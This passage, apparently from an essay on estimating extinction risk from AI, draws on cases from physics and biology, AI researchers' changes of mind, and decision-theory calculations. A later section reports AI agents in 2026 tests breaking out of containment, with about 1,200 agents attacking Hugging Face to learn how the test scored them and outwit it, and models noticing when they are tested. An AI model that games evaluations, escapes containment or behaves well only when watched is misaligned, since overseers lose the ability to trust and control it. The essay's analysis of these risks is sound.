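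The cosmic ray argument also had a gap. In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected limit on the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion, so a defender of the colliders could say that the risk is tiny even if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has much idea what the risk is in that case, so anyone who claims that it is tiny needs to give an argument.

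Extremely small probability estimates are the most vulnerable to this criticism. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a black hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

The example researcher's 0.1% is much less extreme, so a one in a thousand chance of a flaw in her argument would hardly change it. But arguments about future AI systems are surely flawed more often than that. If they fail as often as particle physicists' error ranges did, the possibility of a flaw could outweigh everything else in her estimate, as it does in the safety report. Her colleague's 10% also rests on an argument that may be flawed. If the risk would be lower without that argument, then by the same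 formula he should lower his estimate.

Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments for the collider's safety, which was better than quoting a tiny number. All three would have to fail for the danger to be real. Black holes made in the collider should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If that argument failed too, the long survival of dense stars shows that any such black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

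A researcher might defend 0.1% in the same way. She might believe that AI systems won't develop dangerous aims, that people would notice in time if they did, and that even an unnoticed system couldn't kill or permanently overpower everyone. If each belief independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But they probably aren't independent, because a system capable enough to form and hide dangerous aims is also harder to notice and stop. If the second belief has a 30% chance of being wrong when the first is wrong, and the third has a 50% chance of being wrong when both are, the risk is 10% × 30% × 50%, or 1.5%.

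### Recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s had no theory they could use to calculate the risk of their experiments. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

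As techniques for combining DNA from different species improved, more biologists became worried. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the hazards better, and researchers generally complied. The experiments included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from tumour viruses.

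About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide what should happen next. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended. They had little data, so they guessed how dangerous each experiment would be, ranked the experiments accordingly, and matched the precautions to the ranking. They wanted the riskier work done in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments and let the rest go ahead.

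The fear proved largely excessive. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested it at the US National Institutes of Health with a virus that infects mice. Bacteria carrying the virus's DNA were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed their rules within a few years, and biologists have since done enormous numbers of these experiments without any known epidemic. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Berg continued to defend the Asilomar meeting, because the scientists could not have known the answer in advance and their caution had helped them keep the public's trust.

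The rules became much looser in later decades, and the feared epidemics still did not come. This is better evidence that the precautions were pointless than the early safety record, because laboratories were still following the precautions then.

Of the five cases, this one helps the example researcher most. Leading scientists took a danger in their own field seriously, had no financial reason to exaggerate it, and overestimated it. She can reasonably suspect that her worried colleagues are doing the same. But Rowe and Martin could test the danger by exposing mice to the bacteria under secure conditions, which put nobody at risk even if the worried scientists were right. She can test some steps of the argument about AI in a similar way, but not what happens once a system is more capable than everyone supervising it.

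### Transmissible bird flu

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses.

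A US government advisory board recommended in December 2011 that journals leave out the details, in case someone used them to make a weapon. The following month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting about a year. In their statement, they described the research as important and already being done safely. They paused to allow time to explain its benefits and for governments to discuss the matter, not because they doubted their own judgement. The advisory board then changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and both were published in 2012.

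As the dispute continued, it focused more on accidents than on weapons. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used accident records to estimate the danger. Each year, workers had caught an organism they were studying in about 0.2% of comparable US laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one such infection would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. That made the risk of a pandemic 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory did this work.

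Fouchier replied that his laboratory was much safer than those in the records, with vaccinated staff and extra barriers. He multiplied together the reductions in risk he expected from these precautions and estimated less than one pandemic in billions of years. His figure was at least 100,000 times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of estimate, because a single precaution that worked less well than he assumed, or two that failed together, could matter more than everything in the calculation.

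Governments ended up deciding. In 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, the United States stopped funding some of this research. It allowed funding again in 2017, with an extra review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt until officials wrote a new policy.

As far as anyone knows, the ferret viruses never escaped. That doesn't show who was right, because even Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher figure implies only one pandemic per thousand years of work by one laboratory. Both sides were experts with access to the same accident records, yet after years of argument their estimates still differed by far more than the factor of 100 between the example researcher and her colleague. They disagreed mainly about whether to judge the work by what had happened in similar laboratories, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did, or by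 what Fouchier knew about his own, as he did.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Nobody has made one, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts think making one would take between ten and thirty years.

A few scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack by normal life, but the idea still attracted funders. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 meeting where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting, high-risk ideas that the US National Science Foundation could fund, and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a project to build mirror cells, and that Chinese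 and European agencies supported related work.

Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror life, according to the same article by Ornes. Kate Adamala, one of the recipients of the American grant, began to have doubts of her own, which grew over several months. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse name the biochemist Michael Kay as another scientist who had hoped to help create mirror life and then turned against it.

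In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, could pose major risks. But immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and experiments had shown that mirror proteins often fail to trigger important immune responses. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria could also get enough food from nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would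 not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Their group included immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, as well as people who wanted to build the cells, whereas the collider panels consisted of physicists assessing work in their own field. A synthetic biologist who had never studied immune systems could have been an expert on how to make a mirror bacterium but a poor judge of what it would do once made. The example researcher, whose expertise is in training models, may be in a similar position.

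The warning has critics. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who develops synthetic organisms, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at a gross disadvantage against ordinary ones and wouldn't survive well. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that much of the concern remains speculative because nobody knows how such organisms would behave. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence on immunity is less certain. Scientists could test part of this with mirror molecules, without making anything alive.

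UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life, and several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create it. As of February 2026, the main scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September 2026 to discuss the risks and possible rules. Members of the group behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to make mirror life.

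Some of the warning's authors were arguing against a goal they had worked towards, which makes the warning more credible. But they lost fairly little by giving up that goal. The chemist Jack Szostak, one of the authors, explains in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that chemists can now make useful mirror molecules without mirror cells, and that much of the remaining attraction was the challenge. Researchers who stopped could carry on with most of their work. An AI researcher who gave up capabilities research would usually lose far more, and if she is right that her work is safe, everyone else could lose its benefits too. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so we don't yet know whether the authors were right to be alarmed or whether, like the biologists of 1974, they have overestimated the danger.

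### What the cases can show about AI

These five cases can't show how often scientists' fears come true. People remember them because they were dramatic or because someone wrote about them. Nobody has a list of all the times scientists worried about their work, and many worries must have ended after one conversation. Five other cases could make scientists look much more careful or much more reckless.

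The historical record cannot include a case in which scientists judged an experiment safe and it killed everyone, because nobody would be left to describe it. Every disaster on record is therefore one that people survived, however good or bad scientists have been at judging the risk of extinction.

AI researchers also have no settled theory like the one behind the calculations about the atmosphere. Konopinski could compare the energy that burning air gains with the energy it loses, but nobody knows which quantities to compare to find out whether a future AI system will escape human control. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is a difference of degree, because people who manage risks often have to rely on disputed expert judgements, and the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. That is true, but the engineers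 had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, and the shuttle already existed. The lack of a theory is a problem for anyone who gives an estimate, including the colleague who says 10%.

The example researcher may learn more from how opinion changed among the people who studied each danger than from whether the danger turned out to be real. Physicists who checked the ignition calculation found it convincing, and no group of them continued to put the chance of disaster at 10%. Most biologists who studied recombinant DNA became less worried as results came in, while most of the group that examined mirror life became more worried. In both fields, many people's views moved in a direction they had not expected or wanted. Flu researchers and their critics mostly kept their views, as did the AI specialists and superforecasters after months of argument. The example researcher therefore can't yet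 settle her question by following the people who have studied it.

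## AI researchers who changed their minds, stayed or left

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said publicly that they had come to take the danger of extinction from AI seriously. LeCun still thinks the danger is remote. If anyone counts as peers on this subject, these three do, so the example researcher can't settle much by counting eminent names. She may learn more from their reasons, and from the reasons of less famous researchers who have stayed in their jobs or left.

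### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In the spring of 2023 he decided that it could be much closer, and he left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His main reason was that a thousand copies of a neural network can each study different material and then share what they have learned by exchanging numbers, whereas people have to explain things to each other. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio credits Hinton with this argument and points out that speech carries only about 39 bits a second. If that is right, a computer that learned as well as a brain would soon know far more than any person. LeCun could accept this as a reason to expect AI to overtake people, because it doesn't show that AI would harm them.

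Hinton doesn't claim much confidence in his own estimate of 10% to 20%. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

Bengio's account is more useful to a sceptic, because he explains how he dismissed the arguments before he accepted them. Before Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, Bengio read a draft, which warned that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the warning and carried on with his research. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. He also expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before then. In retrospect, he says he was "somehow looking the other way".

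When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first searched for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than those failures reassured him. He had spent years trying to get neural networks to reason deliberately, and had argued in his papers that they lacked something they needed to do so. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, probably without any basic change in design. Bengio cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

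He held his old view partly because of a belief about timing, which new evidence changed, and partly because the alternative was painful. He writes that people look for reassuring arguments because they want to think their work does good. The example researcher can fairly easily check whether her own view depends on an old belief about timing. If she formed her 0.1% estimate when she thought human-level AI was a century away, and she no longer thinks so, she needs a new reason for it.

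Self-interest does not easily explain Bengio's change of mind. He had worked on AI since 1986, and he says in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He told TIME, in its profile *Yoshua Bengio*, that it was very challenging psychologically to realise that his life's work might be catastrophic. His change of mind is more credible than his continued worry, because since 2025 he has led LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, and he would now find it awkward to announce that the danger was small. He accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking. He also cites Hinton's argument as one of his own reasons, so the fact that both men changed their minds is weaker evidence than it would be if they had done so independently.

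### LeCun's reasons for confidence

LeCun, who worked at Meta for many years before founding AMI Labs, thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, which he thinks contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through her eyes as the largest language models had read. He argues that without a good model of the world, a system can't predict what its actions will do and so can't plan properly.

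He also argues that a language model's mistakes build up, because it writes its answer piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before. If every word has a 1% chance of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, a 500-word answer has only about a 0.7% chance of staying on course (0.99 to the power of 500). This argument looks weak now, because it assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. The Los Angeles Times reports that people already use AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which would hardly be possible if errors always built up like this. His argument about the physical world doesn't depend on that assumption.

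LeCun's case for safety is separate from his doubts about language models. He says intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In his view, humans have that wish because they evolved in groups with hierarchies. Orangutans, he says, are intelligent but mostly solitary, and show little sign of it. He adds that engineers would choose an AI system's objectives. In the design he proposes, the system predicts the results of possible actions and picks the one that best meets its objectives without breaking built-in rules. He expects people to improve those rules gradually, as engineers made jet engines reliable by building, testing and fixing them.

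LeCun's critics reply that instrumental convergence could lead a system to seek control over people even if it had no wish to dominate. He answers that the built-in rules would forbid this. The disagreement is then about whether people can write rules that still hold when a system is better than they are at finding ways round them.

The example researcher trains language models, so she has to be careful about taking comfort from LeCun. He has long complained that nothing in their design makes them obey rules reliably, but he expects them to remain limited, so he isn't worried about them. If she expects her own models to become far more capable than people, she doesn't share his reason for being calm. He also doesn't offer a figure she could adopt. According to Scribner, he calls any estimate a wild guess and says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Depending on how likely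 he thinks nuclear war is, that could be more than 0.1% or much less.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest recent defence of confidence that AI work is safe in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and with people still in charge. A researcher can share this view without thinking AI progress will stop.

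Their argument starts from the difference between inventing a method and using it. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital needs much longer to check that the model is reliable, retrain staff and reorganise work around it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. Organisations have particular reason to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it, although its developer had reported good results.

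Narayanan and Kapoor then separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. They argue that however capable an AI system becomes, people still decide whether to give it money, passwords or control of machinery. People can also limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with other components they don't fully trust. A system that pursued its goals recklessly would usually cause trouble in minor jobs first, so its owners would be unlikely to give it a more important one. The optimists that the Los Angeles Times describes similarly say that even a very strong AI would depend on humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop.

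The obvious weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a system could behave well in minor jobs because it had worked out that people were watching. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that models knowing when they are under test is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that good behaviour is harder to fake over years of ordinary use than in a test, and that slow adoption gives people those years. That reply fails if companies hand over important work to AI systems after a few months.

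They have since made clearer what their confidence depends on. In November 2025 they and several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, published a list of points they agreed on. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved, and that strong artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything people can) would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether that will happen.

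Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They prefer measures that would be useful whoever turns out to be right, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks. This is a serious position for the example researcher to hold, but it doesn't support an estimate of 0.1%, because the objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones.

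### Researchers who stay although they are worried

Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite his estimate of more than 10%. In the post quoted by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he adds that Anthropic is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He does not say in the post why he stays. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* interprets him as accepting the argument that if careful companies stop, whoever worries least will take the lead.

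Competition is one of three reasons that Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* gives for the companies' decision to carry on. The others are that the benefits could outweigh the risks, and that people can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, just as nobody can fully test a spacecraft on the ground. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rejects the argument from competition. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he says that companies overplay the extent to which this is "a pure coordination problem". SMARTmania reports that he thinks they could stop on their own.

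Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls his own estimate of the risk, at least 10%, "ridiculously high". According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, he says that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies won't stop building these systems just because he leaves.

The second half of Nanda's answer is probably true of almost every employee, including those who do the most dangerous work, so it can't justify much on its own. The first half relies on his own judgement that his work makes AI safer, which others dispute. Michael Nielsen, for instance, thinks much alignment work speeds up dangerous progress. Nanda may well be right about his research, but he faces the same difficulty as the example researcher, even though his estimate of field-level risk is a hundred times hers. Even if his reason is good, she can't use it, because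 she does capabilities research and doesn't claim that it lowers the risk.

Some people who worry about AI risk have taken roles at AI companies. Joe Carlsmith spent years studying AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, and announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee in September 2026. He had long believed in a gradual and safe course for AI, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". He became more worried and took a larger part in the industry, so the example researcher can't infer how worried people are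 from where they work.

### Researchers who left

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to The Next Web, he complained that the safety work there and at OpenAI is real but inadequate for the pressure it is under. He said that researchers see the dangers but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up cutting corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of what an insider expects to happen.

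Coxon was less certain about leaving than the headlines suggested. At Stanford University in November 2026, he said, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he still wasn't convinced that staying to do safety research would have less effect, and that he might go back. Coxon and Nanda both believe that the danger is serious and that a worried person should work wherever he can reduce it most, but Coxon doesn't know where that is.

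Alex Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 because Google had sold its AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Journalists often list him with Coxon, and he agrees with Coxon that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone, but that was not why he resigned. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes writing a 25-page alternative contract and sending it to the head of the company, who passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to him. More than 250 employees signed his petition to Google's chief scientist, he writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published under the name turntrout. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner saw no binding concession in it.

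Turner's resignation bears on whether insiders can steer a company, not on how likely extinction is. He argues that if ethically minded staff couldn't win a single binding condition on such a clear issue, people should stop telling themselves that they can change a company from inside. He accepts that the head of Google DeepMind may have prevented something worse. One failed campaign can't show that insiders always fail, and Nanda could answer that his research helps even if he has no say over contracts.

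According to *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026), Nielsen took his well-known online textbook on neural networks offline in late November 2026. Thousands of people had already learned from it, so removing it can have had only a small effect on the risk from the field as a whole.

### Sincerity and numbers

Employees' conduct is some evidence against the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, though, and when a Stanford professor pressed him about them he replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." A cynic could say that alarming claims raise the value of those shares, but Coxon was also calling OpenAI irresponsible, which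 would not obviously raise their value.

Researchers who stay at AI labs have more to explain. According to Zeteo, Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive. Nobody has offered him that trade, so his claim is untested. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was franker, telling Palisade Research in an interview that people should certainly distrust what she says because the lab pays her. But her pay would give her more reason to play down the danger than to warn of extinction.

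Sincere people can be wrong, and their statements don't show how many others agree with them. Palisade's interviewees are disproportionately safety staff and its own contacts, and SMARTmania reports only 22 interviews, 12 of which had been released. Zeteo quotes Anna Wang of Anthropic as saying that worry is common among her peers, but her peers may be unusual. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were.

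The largest public list is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. A copy had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026). Chief scientists signed it, so caution is not confined to a few junior staff. But nobody has published how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign, and signatories could want slower progress for reasons other than extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Zeteo also quotes, calls the present pace "frankly terrifying" and says he doesn't know his probability of literal extinction.

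Public changes of mind are a biased sample too, because a researcher who decides that the danger is small usually goes back to work without writing about it. Suppose that in one year 100 researchers become more worried and another 100 become less worried. If 20 of the first group write about it and only one of the second does, about 95% of the published accounts will describe growing worry, even though opinion as a whole hasn't moved. The survey of published authors remains a better guide to the spread of opinion than resignations, however many there are.

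### Tests that developers thought they had contained

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that the agents that joined the attack did so mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to outwit it.

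Before each of these tests, someone had judged or assumed that the models couldn't reach the outside world. That is far easier to judge than the risk of extinction, because the systems already existed, engineers controlled the computers, and they could have checked for a way out before they started. Skilled people working in their own field still got it wrong at two of the leading companies within a few months.

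These cases can't show that developers are biased towards optimism. If a company wrongly decides that a safe test is dangerous, it cancels the test and nobody hears about the mistake, so only errors in the other direction become public. The cases also don't give a failure rate, because the companies run many tests and most presumably stay contained. But even a low failure rate may not be good enough. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 tests a year and is right about containment in 99.96% of them. It would still expect four escapes a year. That may be tolerable while an escaped agent can only break into a company's computers, but not if a single escape could be catastrophic.

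This is a good reason to have someone else check containment before a test starts. That person needs to be assigned to find a way out of the containment, and to lose nothing by delaying the test. Bringing in outsiders isn't enough, since outside parties had set up the environments in the Anthropic incidents. METR and Redwood came in after the attack, at OpenAI's invitation, so their investigation could explain the failure but couldn't have prevented it.

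The incidents don't support any particular probability of extinction. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Scribner cites, said that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and people found out and responded, as optimists would expect. A worried researcher can answer that his argument required a system to do harm as a means to some ordinary goal, not out of hatred, and that these agents did so.

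The example researcher should probably raise her estimate a little. Suppose she thinks that incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI development is heading for extinction or disempowerment, and a 45% chance if it isn't. She should then double her odds, which raises her estimate from 0.1% to about 0.2%. A colleague who started at 10% and agreed with her about those two chances would go to about 18%. Their estimates would still be far apart, but both would have reason to ask who had checked the next test.

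## How to act while the disagreement lasts

Suppose the example researcher has a training run planned for next month. She doesn't know whether she or her colleague is right, but she has to decide whether to go ahead. She can't decide from her estimate of the risk alone, because a probability that is low enough for one decision can be far too high for another.

### How sure she needs to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting any scientific claim involves an ethical judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. He compares testing a sample to check that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing one to check that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Neither test can prove its claim, but we want much stronger evidence about the drug because a mistake there could kill someone.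 Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before they accepted that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Philosophers now discuss this under the name of inductive risk, which is the chance of being wrong in accepting a claim, weighed by what the error would cost. A simple case shows how the cost sets the standard. Let p be the probability that a project is harmful, G the gain from going ahead if it is harmless, and L the loss if it isn't. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means that

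p < G / (G + L)

If the loss would be 9 times the gain, p, the chance of disaster, has to be below 10%. At 99 times the gain, it has to be below 1%, and at 999 times, below 0.1%. So if a researcher says her project is safe because it has only a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, she is assuming that the disaster would be less than about a thousand times as bad as the project is good.

Judgements about how bad an error would be also affect the evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, a pollutant, for two years. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree, so they voted. A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators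 who rely on her count may leave the public exposed. One who calls every doubtful slide cancerous may cost industry a lot of money for nothing. Since pathologists have to classify every slide, Douglas thinks they should consider which mistake would be worse.

People who test AI systems face similar choices. When a model gives a false answer that could be a slip or a deception, they have to decide how to classify it. If the example researcher's team has always called such answers slips, her 0.1% estimate partly reflects that habit. They also have to decide how many tests are enough, which depends on how much harm a missed fault could do.

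### Reporting a probability and letting others decide

Richard Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956), he imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will mislead one of them. Jeffrey thought she should tell both of them the probability and let each decide what to do.

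This is good advice for a researcher who reports to other people. It also keeps caution from being counted twice. If she thinks the risk is 0.1% but says 1% to be safe, and her managers then add their own safety margin, nobody will know how much caution the final decision contains. A colleague who says 10% partly because extinction would be so terrible makes the same mistake.

But even if she follows Jeffrey's advice, she still has to decide about her own work, because she is in the doctor's position as well as the scientist's. She knows what the training run is for, and if she starts it, she has treated some probability of disaster as low enough, even if she never wrote it down. Jeffrey would agree, since he thought that anyone choosing an action should weigh the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be.

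Even reporting a probability may involve a judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner argued that a scientist who announces a probability has accepted the claim that the probability has that value. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept claims of that kind either, though he admitted that his own view might have fatal difficulties. In practice, a researcher has to decide when to stop checking her argument and say that the risk is 0.1%, and she should check for longer if more depends on it. Douglas adds that people treat a scientist's word as authoritative. If a company starts its training run as soon as its researcher says "0.1%", she has more or less made the decision.

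In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends a similar conclusion, that scientists who advise governments can't, for practical reasons, avoid making value judgements.

### Expected deaths from one project

The example researcher can now try to work out what her own project might cost. Suppose that it raises the field-level risk by one millionth of its size. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and if the catastrophe would kill all of them,

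expected deaths = 8.2 billion × field-level risk × 1/1,000,000

The result depends on whether she uses her own estimate, her colleague's, or a compromise such as the 1% she gets by averaging the two in log odds.

| Field-level risk | Chance of catastrophe that her project adds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 820 |

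The project will almost certainly kill nobody, and the "8" stands for a tiny chance that it tips the world into a disaster that kills everyone. Some of the field-level risk is of disempowerment, which people might survive, so the table overstates deaths but not necessarily harm.

The share of one millionth is invented, because nobody has measured how much one project adds to the risk. A share of one billionth would bring all three figures below one death. The share matters as much as the credence. A researcher who puts the field-level risk at 0.1% but contributes one ten-thousandth of it causes 820 expected deaths, as many as one who puts it at 10% and contributes one millionth. The share could also be negative if the project makes future systems easier to control.

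She has to count the benefits in the same way. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI will one day prevent a fifth of those deaths, or 12 million a year, and that her project brings that day forward by a millionth of a year, or about half a minute. The project then prevents 12 deaths on average, which is more than the 8 it causes if the risk is 0.1%, but far fewer than the 82 it causes if the risk is 1%. On these numbers, whether she should go ahead depends on how far she moves her estimate of the risk towards her colleague's.

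With other numbers, the disagreement doesn't affect what she should do. If the project brought the benefits forward by an hour, it would save about 1,400 lives, and she could go ahead even if her colleague's estimate of 10% were right. If it brought them forward by a second, it would save less than one life, and she should stop even at 0.1%. So before she spends another month arguing about the size of the risk, she should check whether settling it would change what she does.

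If extinction would also prevent the lives of ten times as many people in future generations as are now alive, and she counts those lives as losses, the expected losses rise to 90, 900 and 9,000. The number of lives saved stays at 12, because those are people who would have died during the half minute. She should then stop even on her own estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if someone never exists, so two researchers could agree on every fact about AI and still reach opposite decisions.

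### Delay costs lives

People who want AI to advance quickly can fairly point out that if AI will one day cure common diseases, delaying it out of caution means some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. Those patients have had no more say in the matter than the people a catastrophe would kill.

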